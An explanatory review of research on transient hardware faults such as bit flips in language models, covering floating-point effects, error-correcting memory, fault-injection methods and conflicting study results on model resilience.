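# Transient hardware faults in instruction-tuned language models: what robustness research covers and what it leaves out

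## How a bit flip reaches a language model's answer

A transient hardware fault is a temporary error in a computer chip that corrupts a stored or computed value without damaging the chip. It usually takes the form of a bit flip, in which one binary digit changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Engineers call the effect on the data a soft error. Soft errors can occur in any computer, but a large language model is especially exposed because it consists of billions of stored numbers (its weights) and needs billions of multiplications for every word it produces. A single flip may change nothing, crash the program, or lead to a wrong answer without warning.

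Researchers measure these effects mostly by fault injection, in which they flip bits on purpose and compare the output with that of an undisturbed run. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most such work on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that usually run language models, has dealt with general-purpose programs or with older networks that classify images. Research on the robustness of language models has mostly dealt with hostile inputs and with the accuracy lost when developers store weights in fewer bits. Few studies in either field cover random faults in language models. These faults matter particularly on edge devices, such as phones, vehicle computers, robots and satellites, which run a model locally, sometimes for weeks without a restart.

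### From prompt to answer

Most models that people talk to are instruction-tuned. Developers first train a base model only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a large body of text. A base model may follow a question with three more questions, because lists of questions are common in text. Developers then train it further on instructions with good responses, and often on ratings of its own responses, so that it follows instructions, keeps to a requested format and declines some requests. The names of instruction-tuned models often end in "Instruct" or "Chat". The further training changes the values of the weights but normally not their number or the sequence of calculations, so an error caused by a bit flip passes through the same calculations in both kinds of model.

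An error caused by a bit flip reaches the model's answer through a stack of near-identical blocks. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) tests Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, a small Microsoft model with 32 of these blocks. Each block has an attention part, which lets every token draw on earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's numbers separately. Both consist mainly of linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights that the chip fetches from memory. *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) reports that linear layers account for 94% of the computation in Llama2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, for a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

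The GPU generates an answer in two stages, prefill and decoding. In prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt together. For each token, every attention part computes a key and a value, two lists of numbers used to locate that token and take information from it when processing later tokens. The GPU stores these in the KV cache, and prefill ends with the first token of the answer. Decoding then produces the rest one token at a time. At each step, the GPU runs the newest token through all the blocks, reads the KV cache, adds an entry to it and produces the next token. The cache saves the GPU from reprocessing the conversation at every step, but the GPU must still read the weights again for each new token.

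At the end of a forward pass, the model has a score for every token in its vocabulary, which contains 128,256 tokens in Llama 3.2. Under greedy decoding, the software picks the token with the highest score. A fault therefore changes the next token only if it changes which token has the highest score, and many disturbances are too small to do that.

### Where flips come from

Particle strikes are the classic cause of bit flips. Neutrons from cosmic rays, or alpha particles from a chip's own packaging, release electric charge as they pass through the silicon. According to *ITHICA* (2026), a paper on errors from defective chips, this charge can collect at a transistor and flip the state of the circuit. In a memory cell, the wrong bit stays until something rewrites the cell. In the logic that does the calculating, the strike causes a brief voltage spike, which can cause an error only if a storage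 element captures it.

As transistors shrink, lower supply voltages reduce the charge needed to flip a bit, but smaller cells are harder to hit, as Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe-NEureka*, a design for an AI chip on satellites. The total number of soft errors still rises because designers pack so many more cells into an AI chip. A single strike also upsets several bits at once more often than it used to, which matters for protecting memory.

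Timing faults can also flip bits. A circuit needs time to settle before the next clock tick, and it needs longer when the voltage drops. If the tick comes too soon, the chip records a stale or incomplete value. *A Survey of fault models and fault tolerance methods* (2022) lists drastic swings in temperature and voltage as causes of these faults. Some designers deliberately risk them by lowering the voltage to save energy.

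A permanent fault is a physical flaw in the hardware, which may come from wear or from a manufacturing defect that the factory's tests missed. In the simplest case, as *LLM-PRISM* (2026) describes, a point in the circuit stays at 0 or at 1 whatever the input. Only replacing the hardware fixes a permanent fault. Intermittent faults come and go, often at a particular voltage or clock frequency, and are often early signs of a permanent fault, according to *Overlapping Error Correction Codes on Two-Dimensional Structures* (2025). A transient fault occurs at random, and rewriting the data removes it.

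Papers draw the line between transient and intermittent faults in different places. *ITHICA* reserves "transient" for particle strikes. Chai and colleagues add fluctuations of temperature and voltage, and Huang and colleagues add "silicon decay", which sounds like the wear that other authors count as permanent. *A Fault-tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications* (2016) offers a workable rule: a transient fault comes from something in the environment, such as electromagnetic interference, and an intermittent fault comes from a flaw inside the component that shows only under certain conditions. By that rule, the fault is transient if a single dip in the power supply upsets a healthy chip, and intermittent if a weak circuit fails every time the voltage falls to the same level.

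Software bugs are design faults present in every copy of the program, even on healthy hardware. Many are easy to tell from soft errors because the same input always triggers them, as with a missing check for division by zero. Others, called Heisenbugs, depend on subtle combinations of the system's state and its environment, and to an observer they may look just like bit flips. Restarting the machine may make either problem go away, so a single odd answer from a deployed model is poor evidence of a hardware fault.

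### What error-correcting memory misses

An error-correcting code (ECC) adds check bits to the data in memory. Each check bit records whether a group of bits contains an even or an odd number of ones. In a seven-bit Hamming code, the check bits are at positions 1, 2 and 4. Position 5 belongs to the groups of checks 1 and 4, because 1 + 4 = 5. If bit 5 flips, checks 1 and 4 fail at the next read, and the decoder adds their positions to locate the error and flips bit 5 back.

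If bits 3 and 5 both flip, check 1 still passes, because it covers both bits and the two changes cancel. Check 2 fails because of bit 3, and check 4 fails because of bit 5. The decoder adds 2 and 4 and flips bit 6, which was correct, so the word now has three wrong bits. In *HARP*, Patel, Oliveira and Mutlu (2021) call this a miscorrection. It can happen in practice because modern LPDDR4 and DDR5 memory chips use single-error-correcting Hamming codes of this kind internally.

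Server memory commonly uses a stronger scheme, SECDED (single error correction, double error detection), which adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, as *Using ECC DRAM to Adaptively Increase Memory Capacity* (2017) describes. One way to build it is to add a parity check over the whole word. Two flips leave the overall parity unchanged but make other checks fail, so the hardware can detect and report the double error, though it cannot correct it. Three flips can still produce the same check results as a single flip.

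ECC also protects only stored data. If an arithmetic unit produces a wrong product, the memory computes check bits for it as usual, and every later check passes. Huang and colleagues also point out that some GPUs, and some of the places where a GPU stores data, lack full ECC.

Because of these gaps, experimenters differ in how many bits they flip. Huang and colleagues flip a single bit by default, partly because protection is incomplete and partly because one bit is the smallest possible disturbance. Sun and colleagues assume ECC throughout the registers, caches and memory, so they flip two bits of the same weight to imitate a memory fault, because ECC cannot correct such a pair. SECDED would still detect the pair, however, and the machine would then normally raise an error. Two flips in one word reach the model silently only under a weaker code or on a system that ignores the error report.

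### One weight, bit by bit

What a flip does to a number depends on which bit it hits. Language models often store each weight in 16 bits, in one of two formats. BF16 has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. FP16 has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits. The exponent sets the scale of the number and the mantissa fills in the detail. Apart from a few special patterns, the values are:

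- BF16: (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + mantissa/128)
- FP16: (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + mantissa/1024)

Take a weight of 0.5, which is 2^−1. In BF16 the exponent field must hold 126, so the bits are 0 01111110 0000000. In FP16 the field holds 14, and the bits are 0 01110 0000000000. A single flip then gives the following:

| Bit that flips | 0.5 in BF16 becomes | 0.5 in FP16 becomes |
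|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38 | 2^15 = 32,768 |
| Next exponent bit | 2^−65, about 2.7 × 10^−20 | 2^−9, about 0.002 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 | 1 |
| Top mantissa bit | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | about 0.504 | about 0.5005 |

In BF16, flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 128 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38. In FP16, the same flip adds only 16, so the factor is 65,536. A typical weight of 0.02 would grow to about 1,300 in FP16 and to about 7 × 10^36 in BF16.

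The effect also depends on whether the bit flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The top exponent bit is 0 for every number smaller than 2 in magnitude, which includes nearly all of a language model's weights, so flipping it almost always makes the weight far larger. If the magnitude is between 1 and 2, the result is infinity or "not a number". For larger numbers the bit is already 1, and flipping it shrinks them to almost nothing. A random flip in a 16-bit weight has a 1 in 16 chance of hitting this bit. Weights stored as small integers have no exponent, which limits how much one flip can change them.

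The same arithmetic applies to intermediate results. Many of these use FP32, a 32-bit GPU format with eight exponent bits, like BF16. Chai and colleagues traced a case in which one flip in a GPU register changed a value of about 0.2 to about 6.8 × 10^37, again a factor of 2^128. Later multiplications carried the error into other results, and the model's output was wrong.

### How the error spreads

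A memory fault, such as a flip in a stored weight, spreads differently from a computational fault, which is a flip in an intermediate result. A linear layer computes Y = XW, where X is the input matrix with one row for each token, W is the weight matrix and Y is the output. The entry of Y for token i and feature j is the sum, over all k, of X(i,k) × W(k,j). If a fault adds d to the single weight W(k,j), feature j of the output changes by X(i,k) × d for every token i, and the next layer mixes this error into all the other features.

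If a fault adds d to the output Y(i,j), only token i is wrong. The next linear layer spreads the error across all of that token's features, but the other tokens remain correct until an attention layer combines them with token i. Sun and colleagues traced both patterns by flipping the top exponent bit at the same position, once in a weight matrix and once in that layer's output. When the flip was in the output, the next normalization layer, which rescales each token's numbers to a standard size, masked the error.

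During decoding, X has a single row, and how long an error lasts matters more than how far it spreads. A wrong weight stays wrong for every later token and conversation until something rewrites it. A flip in the KV cache lasts as long as the cache does, usually until the conversation ends. A computational fault lasts for only one calculation, but its effects can persist. The disturbed pass writes keys and values into the KV cache, and the model uses them to compute later tokens. If the fault changes the token the model produces, the model also generates every later token from the changed text. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a plus sign in the second step of a mathematics solution became a minus sign, and the final answer was wrong.

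### Masked, silent or crashed

Reliability engineers separate a fault, which is a cause, from an error, which is a wrong state inside the system, and from a failure, which is a departure from what the system is supposed to do. Here the particle strike is the fault, the corrupted weight is the error and the wrong answer is the failure. Many errors never become failures, so fault-injection studies commonly sort their runs by outcome:

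- A masked fault leaves the output as it was or, in some studies, leaves the answer correct.
- Silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong result without any error signal.
- A detected crash stops the program. The usual technical name is detected unrecoverable error, or DUE.

Crashes come largely from flips in the integers that a GPU uses as memory addresses, because the hardware or its driver detects addresses that are out of range or misaligned. But a corrupted address can still be valid. In another case that Chai and colleagues traced, the GPU wrote a correct value to the wrong address without triggering an error, and the result was SDC. SDC is "silent" because the machine reports no error, though a human reader may notice the fault in the output. Sun and colleagues count as SDC both answers that degenerate into repeated or meaningless tokens and fluent answers that contain wrong information.

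Researchers define a wrong result differently. Chai and colleagues count a result as wrong if any token differs from the fault-free output. In multiple-choice and mathematics tasks, Sun and colleagues count silent data corruption (SDC) only if the final answer is incorrect.

Suppose a user asks how many pencils there are in three boxes of twelve. The model would normally reply that 3 × 12 = 36, so there are 36 pencils, but a flipped bit changes the working to 12 + 12 + 12 = 36 and leaves the answer the same. This is SDC if any changed token counts, but a masked fault if only a wrong answer does. Sun and colleagues found that models sometimes recover from wrong tokens in their reasoning and still reach the correct result. Changed tokens can also be far more common than any loss of quality. When the same researchers corrupted only the routing layers of one model during a translation task, at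 least 37% of the runs contained a changed token, while the translation score fell by 2.1%.

Nothing has gone wrong for the person with the pencils, so the final answer seems the better guide to harm. But checking only the final answer would also pass a reply with a false intermediate step, or one whose new wording breaks a program that has to read it. Comparing tokens catches every visible effect of the fault but doesn't measure how much those effects matter. SDC rates from the two kinds of study therefore aren't directly comparable. On the same runs, if the undisturbed answers were right, comparing tokens will count at least as many SDCs as checking final answers.

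That condition matters because models also make mistakes on fault-free hardware. Sun and colleagues compare each final answer with the official solution, so their definition, read literally, would count a question that the model always gets wrong as SDC even if the fault had no effect. They allow for this by dividing the score with faults by the score without them. Chai and colleagues avoid the problem in their accuracy tests by choosing questions that the model answers correctly without faults. Huang and colleagues report accuracy before and after injection, so a right answer that turns wrong and a wrong answer that turns right cancel out.

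Neither meaning fits everyday use very well. Comparing tokens requires a model that gives the same output every time, so Huang and colleagues switch off random sampling. Many chatbots leave it on, and two fault-free replies to the same prompt may differ from the first word onward. Judging the final answer requires a question with a definite answer. For requests such as writing a letter or a summary, which have no such answer, researchers instead score how closely the text resembles a reference.

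## Fault-injection experiments on language models

Researchers can inject a fault into a number in the model's matrices, a register that a processor instruction uses, or a storage element inside a simulated chip. Injecting faults closer to the hardware reveals more kinds of failure but makes each run slower. The choice of location also explains several disagreements between the published studies.

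### Three levels of injection

Algorithm-level injection tools represent the model as a sequence of layers and leave out the chip. Sun and colleagues use hooks, a feature of the PyTorch software library that runs extra code whenever a layer finishes its calculation. For a computational fault, the hook flips one or two bits of one number in the layer's output and passes the altered output on. For a memory fault, they flip two bits of a stored weight before the model starts on a prompt and flip them back afterwards. Huang and colleagues built a similar tool, LLMFI, which also lets users choose when the fault occurs. In one test, LLMFI lengthened a run from about 0.8 to about 0.9 seconds, a small enough slowdown to make large experiments practical.

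An algorithm-level tool injects faults into the model's matrices, which contain no memory addresses or loop counters, so it misses the crashes caused by flips in those. It also assumes that every hardware fault corrupts a layer's output. In the University of British Columbia (UBC) thesis *Resilience assessment of machine learning applications under hardware faults*, Agarwal (2023) objects to this assumption in TensorFI, an algorithm-level tool for the TensorFlow library. In a real processor, some flips vanish before the layer finishes, for instance because nothing reads the register again. According to the UBC project page *Resilience Assessment of ML Models under Hardware Faults*, TensorFI underestimated the reliability of six machine-learning programs by a factor of 3.5 on average, compared with a tool that flips bits in instructions. The same objection applies to hooks that alter a layer's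 output, but not to flips in stored weights, where the corrupted number is itself the fault.

Instruction-level tools flip a bit in a register, a small storage slot that holds numbers an instruction works on. Chai and colleagues extended NVBitFI, one of these tools, and ran it on a real Nvidia A100 GPU. The tool first records a run without faults. It then randomly picks a kernel (a program that the GPU runs as a unit), an instruction in that kernel, a register and a bit, and flips that bit when the GPU reaches the instruction on the next run. Registers hold addresses and counters as well as weights and activations, so these experiments produce crashes as well as wrong answers. The method is slow because summarizing a single passage took trillions of instructions, so Chai and colleagues tested individual examples instead of whole datasets. A register flip also disappears as soon as the GPU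 overwrites the register, so it doesn't reproduce the effect of a weight that stays wrong in memory.

LLTFI, the tool behind the UBC comparison, injects faults at a slightly higher level. It flips bits in the compiler's intermediate representation, a generic instruction language that the compiler translates for a particular processor. *Quantifying the Accuracy of High-Level Fault Injection Techniques for Hardware Faults* (Wei, Thomas and colleagues, 2014) compared an earlier injector of this type with one that alters real x86 instructions. On standard benchmark programs, the two gave nearly the same SDC rates, but the higher-level tool did not reproduce crashes accurately.

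A microarchitecture-level experiment simulates the chip clock cycle by clock cycle and flips bits in its internal registers and control units. It can show which hardware faults reach an instruction, and in what form. Chai and colleagues point out that such simulation can be orders of magnitude slower than a real GPU. The simulators also describe older chips, because manufacturers don't publish their recent designs. None of the experiments described here works at this level, so they don't show whether the usual single bit flip is realistic. Sangchoolie, Pattabiraman and Karlsson (2021) cite earlier findings that many soft errors in microprocessors reach the software as several wrong bits. Flipping one bit in a register or an activation may understate the effect of those errors.

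### The dispute over resilience

*Resilience Assessment of Large Language Models under Transient Hardware Faults* (Agarwal, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2023) concluded that language models are "quite resilient" overall. The study used LLTFI to test five models, including BERT, GPT-2 and T5. These models are tiny by current standards, with 38.9 million to 222.9 million weights according to Sun and colleagues. According to a summary that the blogger monkemanx (2026) posted under the paper's title, Agarwal and colleagues ran more than 210,000 injections into floating-point instructions on a CPU. Between 0.2% and 1.9% of the faults changed the output, averaging 0.9%. Monkemanx writes that the study left out faults in stored weights because ECC usually protects memory, and faults in control logic because those usually cause crashes.

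Some of the changes were harmless. In UBC's example, T5 translated "The House rose and observed a minute's silence" into French. After one fault, the model wrote "Le Parlement" instead of "L'Assemblée", which is still a fair translation. But after another, it produced a sentence about someone called Zaharie having had the opportunity to speak.

Two years later, Sun and colleagues countered that language models are not truly resilient. They criticized the earlier study for using small models, testing only ten inputs per dataset and comparing outputs word by word, which can misjudge a reworded answer that means the same. In a much larger experiment, they tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B, along with models fine-tuned for translation and summarization, on nine datasets. Five contain multiple-choice questions, and the other four cover the generative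 tasks of mathematics, translation, summarization and question answering. For each multiple-choice or mathematics input, they made 1,000 runs, each with one fault at a random place in the linear layers. In total, they injected over 13 million faults and used about 4,800 GPU-hours.

The experiments compared three kinds of fault: one flipped bit in a layer's output, two flipped bits in the same output number, and two flipped bits in the same weight. They left out single-bit faults in weights on the assumption that error-correcting code (ECC) memory would correct them.

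Across all experiments, performance fell by an average of 2.28% relative to the fault-free runs. The largest fall was 13.09%, for Qwen2.5-7B with memory faults on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Falcon3-7B's performance fell by 9.36% in the same test. The average fall was 3.2% on generative tasks and 1.65% on multiple-choice tasks. In multiple-choice tests, the model only scores the listed options, and a small disturbance rarely changes which one scores highest, whereas a generated answer can go wrong at any token.

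Sun and colleagues also sorted the wrong GSM8K answers into distorted ones, which are gibberish, and subtly wrong ones, which read normally. Subtly wrong answers were the majority in every test except Qwen2.5-7B with memory faults. Subtle errors caused by faults would be worrying because users can spot gibberish far more easily than a plausible wrong number. However, Sun and colleagues judged answers against the official solution, so the subtly wrong group would also include a model's ordinary mistakes. Some answers in this group followed flips in the lowest mantissa bit, which change a number by less than 1%. This is consistent with many of the subtly wrong answers being unrelated to the fault.

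Memory faults distorted 13.28% of outputs, and computational faults distorted between 0.89% and 1.21%. (These appear to be Qwen's figures, since Falcon's rate under computational faults was below 0.1%.) Two random flips in a 16-bit weight have a 12.5% chance of hitting the top exponent bit, because 15 of the 120 possible pairs of bits include it. If a flip hits that bit, the model writes gibberish, and otherwise it usually answers as before. The 12.5% chance is close to both the share of outputs distorted by memory faults and the 13.09% loss of accuracy, so this one bit position could account for nearly all of the largest loss in the study.

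The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Agarwal and colleagues flipped bits only in calculations, where Sun and colleagues also found small effects. The large losses come from corrupted weights, which the 2023 experiments excluded. Whether that exclusion was reasonable depends on the memory, since without ECC even a single flipped bit in a weight goes undetected.

All these percentages also apply only when a fault has occurred. Sun and colleagues inject exactly one fault into every run and don't estimate how often faults would occur without injection. If bit flips are rare enough, a model can be fragile in their sense and still almost never fail.

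### When and where a fault does most harm

Huang and colleagues built LLMFI to compare faults that occur at different times and in different places. They tested Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, deepseek-llm-7b-chat and gemma-7b, which have between 3.8 and 8.5 billion weights, on thirteen tasks: seven in reasoning, two multilingual, two in mathematics and two in programming. They flipped a single bit in each run and made ten runs per input for each kind of fault and each stage.

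The experiments treat the first token as a separate stage from prefill and decoding. The model runs the last prompt token again by itself to produce the first token of the answer, so that a fault can strike that step alone. The table gives the average accuracy of the three models, in percent, on four of the tasks. ARC and BoolQ are question sets with fixed answer options, and HumanEval is a set of short programming problems whose solutions must pass tests.

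| Task | No fault | Prefill, computational | Prefill, memory | First token, computational | First token, memory | Decode, computational | Decode, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 76.31 | 75.73 | 74.93 | 73.41 | 75.82 | 76.22 | 76.31 |
| BoolQ | 83.71 | 82.81 | 82.05 | 79.47 | 83.12 | 83.71 | 83.71 |
| GSM8K | 61.22 | 60.39 | 59.29 | 59.97 | 59.02 | 60.47 | 60.23 |
| HumanEval | 42.43 | 40.18 | 38.23 | 38.48 | 37.43 | 41.99 | 41.85 |

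On ARC and BoolQ, the first token is practically the answer, so a computational fault at that step lowers accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points, while a fault at any later step has almost no effect. The largest drop is in programming, where a memory fault in the first-token stage lowers the HumanEval score by 5 points, or about 12% of the programs that the models would otherwise have got right. In the generative tasks, memory faults do more damage than computational ones because the wrong weight distorts every later token.

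The small losses from decode-stage faults may understate the damage such faults can do. LLMFI picks one step at random from a run of up to 512 tokens on HumanEval, so many faults strike after a short program is already complete. Low baseline accuracy can also hide damage. On XCOPA, a reasoning test that emphasizes languages with few speakers online, the models did little better than guessing even without faults, so faults could lower their accuracy only slightly.

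Where a fault occurs matters less than when it occurs, except in the last few blocks. When Huang and colleagues injected computational faults into Phi-3.5-mini one block at a time, accuracy on ARC stayed between 81.26% and 82.21% for the first 29 blocks and fell to between 80.16% and 80.39% for the last three. Later blocks can dilute the error from an early fault, but the output of the last block goes almost directly into the token scores.

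Within the last block, faults in the down-projection did the most harm, reducing accuracy on BoolQ to 76.78% for Phi, 72.13% for DeepSeek and 74.58% for Gemma, a loss of 7 to 10 points. An MLP first widens each token's list of numbers, in Phi's case from 3,072 to 16,384, and the down-projection then shrinks it back. Faults in the widening layer did the least harm. Huang and colleagues conclude that widening spreads an error thinly and shrinking concentrates it. Position could explain the result equally well. The output of the down-projection goes straight into the running total that the next step uses, whereas an error in the widening layer still has to pass through the rest of the MLP. Because the layers differ in both respects, comparing them can't separate the two explanations.

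Chai and colleagues found a similar weakness near the output. They measured how often the model's output was wrong once an error had reached a given component. This error rate was about 3% to 6% for attention and MLP parts and generally below 2% for normalization layers. The final layer, which computes the token scores, was the most vulnerable component in all six models, with an error rate above 18% in Qwen3-0.6B. Early blocks could also be vulnerable. In Llama3.2-3B, the first block had by far the highest error rate, at nearly 30%.

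Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs*, also found that the model was most vulnerable near the input. They used GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of sentences and flipped bits in 0.1% to 10% of the numbers in one part of the model at a time. Flips in the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, did the most damage, and flips in the normalization layers did the least. Among the intermediate results, those closest to the input were the most sensitive. With so many simultaneous errors, every layer adds new damage to what it receives, and the errors have little chance of being diluted in the way Huang and colleagues saw after a single flip.

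The accuracy levels in the GPT-2 experiments are harder to interpret. If a rate of 0.1% means that one weight in a thousand has a flipped bit, GPT-2's 124 million weights would contain about 124,000 flips. In a 32-bit format, nearly 4,000 of them would hit the top exponent bit. Chen and colleagues counted only 1,445 weights larger than 2 in magnitude, so almost all of those flips would make a weight enormous. Yet they report an accuracy of 81.31% with errors at that rate throughout the model, where guessing would give about 50%. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, one such flip was often enough to make a model produce gibberish. The two results are hard to reconcile, so it would be risky to treat the GPT-2 rates as counts of real faults.

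For specialized AI chips, Xie and colleagues' ReaLM project compared how faults affect different layers, bit positions and components. Chai and colleagues describe it as a joint design of algorithm and circuit. Chip designers often keep the supply voltage higher than necessary to prevent errors, and the project aimed to save energy by letting models that tolerate some errors run at a lower voltage.

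### Crashes and multiple faults

Hooks in a model's layers reveal only wrong numbers. Chai and colleagues could also observe program failures, and found that crashes were much more common than silent errors. They tested two sizes each of GPT-2, Llama3.2 and Qwen3, from 124 million to 3.2 billion weights. With one random bit flip, 21.7% of runs either crashed or produced at least one different token. In a separate experiment that fixed the flipped bit's position within a 32-bit register, flips in the lower positions crashed the program in about 17% of runs on average and silently changed the output in fewer than 1%.

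The exception was bit 30, the top exponent bit of a 32-bit floating-point number. Flipping it caused silent data corruption (SDC) in 23.4% of runs with GPT-2 and 24.2% with Llama3.2. If each of the other 31 bits causes SDC in about 1% of runs or fewer, a flip at a random position silently changes the output in roughly 1–2% of runs, and bit 30 accounts for about half of those cases. This is close to the 0.9% average that Agarwal and colleagues reported for their 2023 experiments, although they used a CPU and mostly different models. If crashes are excluded, the description of models as "quite resilient" to faults in calculations has held up reasonably well.

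More than 90% of the crashes had an identifiable cause, such as an address outside the permitted range, a register that didn't exist or an illegal operand. Chai and colleagues examined 200 cases of silent data corruption in the GPU code and traced 89% to wrong numbers and 11% to wrong addresses. Algorithm-level tools would therefore miss the crashes and roughly a tenth of the silent errors.

Vulnerability depended heavily on the type of instruction. Bit shifts, logical operations and address calculations were the most vulnerable, but they are rare in a language model. The matrix-multiplication instruction, which a GPU executes constantly during inference, was among the least vulnerable.

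Chai and colleagues also injected up to eight flips into a run, and the share of crashed or changed runs rose to 85.6%. Independent faults would produce almost the same share. If a run has a 78.3% chance of finishing unchanged after one flip, its chance after eight is 0.783^8, or about 14%, so about 86% of runs should crash or change. The faults therefore hardly seem to reinforce one another. Crashes grew much faster than SDC as the number of flips rose, probably because a program that has crashed can no longer finish with a wrong answer. Eight independent soft errors during one answer would be very unusual on ordinary hardware. Sun and colleagues inject only one because they consider even two in the same answer extremely unlikely.

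One particle can flip two bits in the same word. Huang and colleagues tested such double flips in the weights of Phi-3.5-mini during prefill. Averaged over the thirteen tasks, accuracy was 65.5% without faults, 64.0% with a single flip and 61.9% with a double flip. The loss a little more than doubled, from 1.6 to 3.6 points. A second flip also doubles the chance of hitting the top exponent bit, from 6.25% to 12.5%, which would explain most of the added loss.

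### How damage spreads or fades

According to Sun and colleagues, memory faults do more harm because a corrupted weight affects a column of the output, and therefore every token, while a corrupted activation at first affects only one token's row. They credit normalization with containing the row errors.

Many current models use root-mean-square normalization. For a token with features x₁ to xₙ, the layer computes

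yⱼ = gⱼ × xⱼ / √((x₁² + … + xₙ²) / n)

where gⱼ is a multiplier learned in training. Take a token with 3,072 features, all about 1 in size, and set every multiplier to 1. If a fault raises one feature to 10, the root mean square rises only to about 1.02, and the other features barely change. If the fault raises it to 1,000, the root mean square is about 18. The faulty feature then comes out at about 55, and it can never exceed the square root of 3,072, which is about 55.4, however large the error was. But the other 3,071 features shrink to about 0.055, and most of the information about that token is lost.

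Normalization limits the size of an error but does not repair the token. After a computational fault, that may be enough, because the other tokens are intact and the attention layers can still use them. After a memory fault, every token has an error in the same feature, and if the error is large, no token is left intact. Normalization also fails to contain the error if a value overflows to infinity, because dividing infinity by infinity gives "not a number", as does any calculation that uses the result.

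The structure of the blocks provides some protection against moderate errors. Each attention or MLP part adds its output to a running total for the token, called the residual connection, so an error in one part is only a small share of the sum. Huang and colleagues attribute the stability of the early and middle blocks to these additions and the nonlinear functions inside the MLP. However, the running total bypasses normalization, so a huge error stays in it and dominates every later block.

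If the disturbance changes a token, the wrong token becomes part of the text the model reads at later steps. Huang and colleagues tested how much the timing matters by injecting faults at steps 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 of Phi's answers. The model was less likely to recover from early faults than from late ones. They then took one GSM8K problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth step from 4 to 64. Accuracy stayed near 100% at most steps but fell by up to 10% at two. They suspect that such steps produce the tokens that matter to the reasoning, such as a number used in the calculation, while a word like "the" can change without consequences.

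The way the software chooses tokens can also stop an error. Sun and colleagues compared greedy decoding with beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and picks the one with the highest overall probability. A wrong token makes its continuation less probable, so beam search can pick another candidate instead. Under computational faults, beam search clearly helped the two models fine-tuned for translation and summarization, but the improvement for the general models was not statistically significant.

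Step-by-step reasoning gives the model another chance to recover from a fault. When Sun and colleagues let Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B reason through GSM8K problems, computational faults during the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged. Both models lost more accuracy when they gave only the final number. The comparison somewhat favours reasoning, because the computational faults in the reasoning runs never hit the final answer. Memory faults still reduced accuracy by about 10% with reasoning, since a corrupted weight also affects the tokens the model might use to correct itself.

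### Why the results conflict

Sun and colleagues found GSM8K the most vulnerable of their nine datasets, with an average loss of 3.85%. Chai and colleagues, whose experiments differed from Sun's in almost every respect, describe the same dataset as relatively robust. With some models, about 60% of their runs still gave the right answer after eight bit flips.

| | Sun and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Chai and colleagues |
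|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | One or two flips in a layer's output, or two in a weight | One flip in a layer's output or in a weight | One to eight flips in GPU registers |
| GSM8K questions | A fixed selection from the dataset | Questions whether or not the model can answer them | Only questions that the model answers correctly without faults |
| Crashes | Not represented | Not represented | Count as failures |
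| Models tested on GSM8K | Two models with about 7 billion weights | Three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights | Six models with 0.1 to 3.2 billion weights |

The type of fault explains most of the conflict. Sun and colleagues report losses of 13.09% and 9.36% on GSM8K from memory faults. If their average loss of 3.85% is a plain mean over two models and three kinds of fault, the four results for computational faults average less than 0.2%. Chai and colleagues inject only computational faults, and the two studies agree on those. Huang and colleagues tested both kinds with the same tool, which provides a further check. Phi lost at most 0.13 points on GSM8K to computational faults but up to 2.8 points to memory faults. DeepSeek showed the same tendency more weakly. Gemma was an exception, because its largest loss, 3.2 points, came from a computational fault in the first-token stage.

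The measure of success also contributes to GSM8K's apparent robustness. In Chai and colleagues' experiments, GSM8K held up about as well as three other tasks with a definite right answer, and it looks robust mainly in comparison with WikiText-2 and XSum. They scored WikiText-2 by how well the model predicted the text and XSum by how closely its summary matched a reference. These scores can register small changes anywhere in a passage, while a GSM8K answer is scored only on its final number. Their choice of questions may also make GSM8K look more robust. GPT-2 solves only 1.14% of the dataset and Llama3.2-1B only 6.6%, so a question that one of these models reliably gets right is hardly typical.

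Model choice could still play a part, because the two studies have no models in common. GSM8K also may not be the most fragile kind of task. Neither study included programming, and in the LLMFI results, the relative performance drop from a memory fault in the first-token stage is about three times as large on HumanEval as on GSM8K.

The findings on model size also look contradictory. Sun and colleagues saw no clear trend in multiple-choice tests of Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Chai and colleagues found that the larger model in each of three families had fewer failures overall but was less reliable on GSM8K. Their overall figure counts both crashes and silent data corruption (SDC), and crashes depend largely on how the GPU code handles addresses, so the figure doesn't necessarily track answer accuracy.

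The disagreement over mixture-of-experts models is harder to resolve. In these models, each block has several alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. A bit flip in an expert's weights doesn't affect a token that the router sends elsewhere, so one would expect these models to be more resilient than dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Huang and colleagues found this for memory faults. During prefill, Phi-3.5-MoE-instruct lost 0.66 points on ARC and 1.50 on BoolQ, while the dense Phi-3.5-mini lost 1.38 and 2.33. Computational faults affected the two models about equally.

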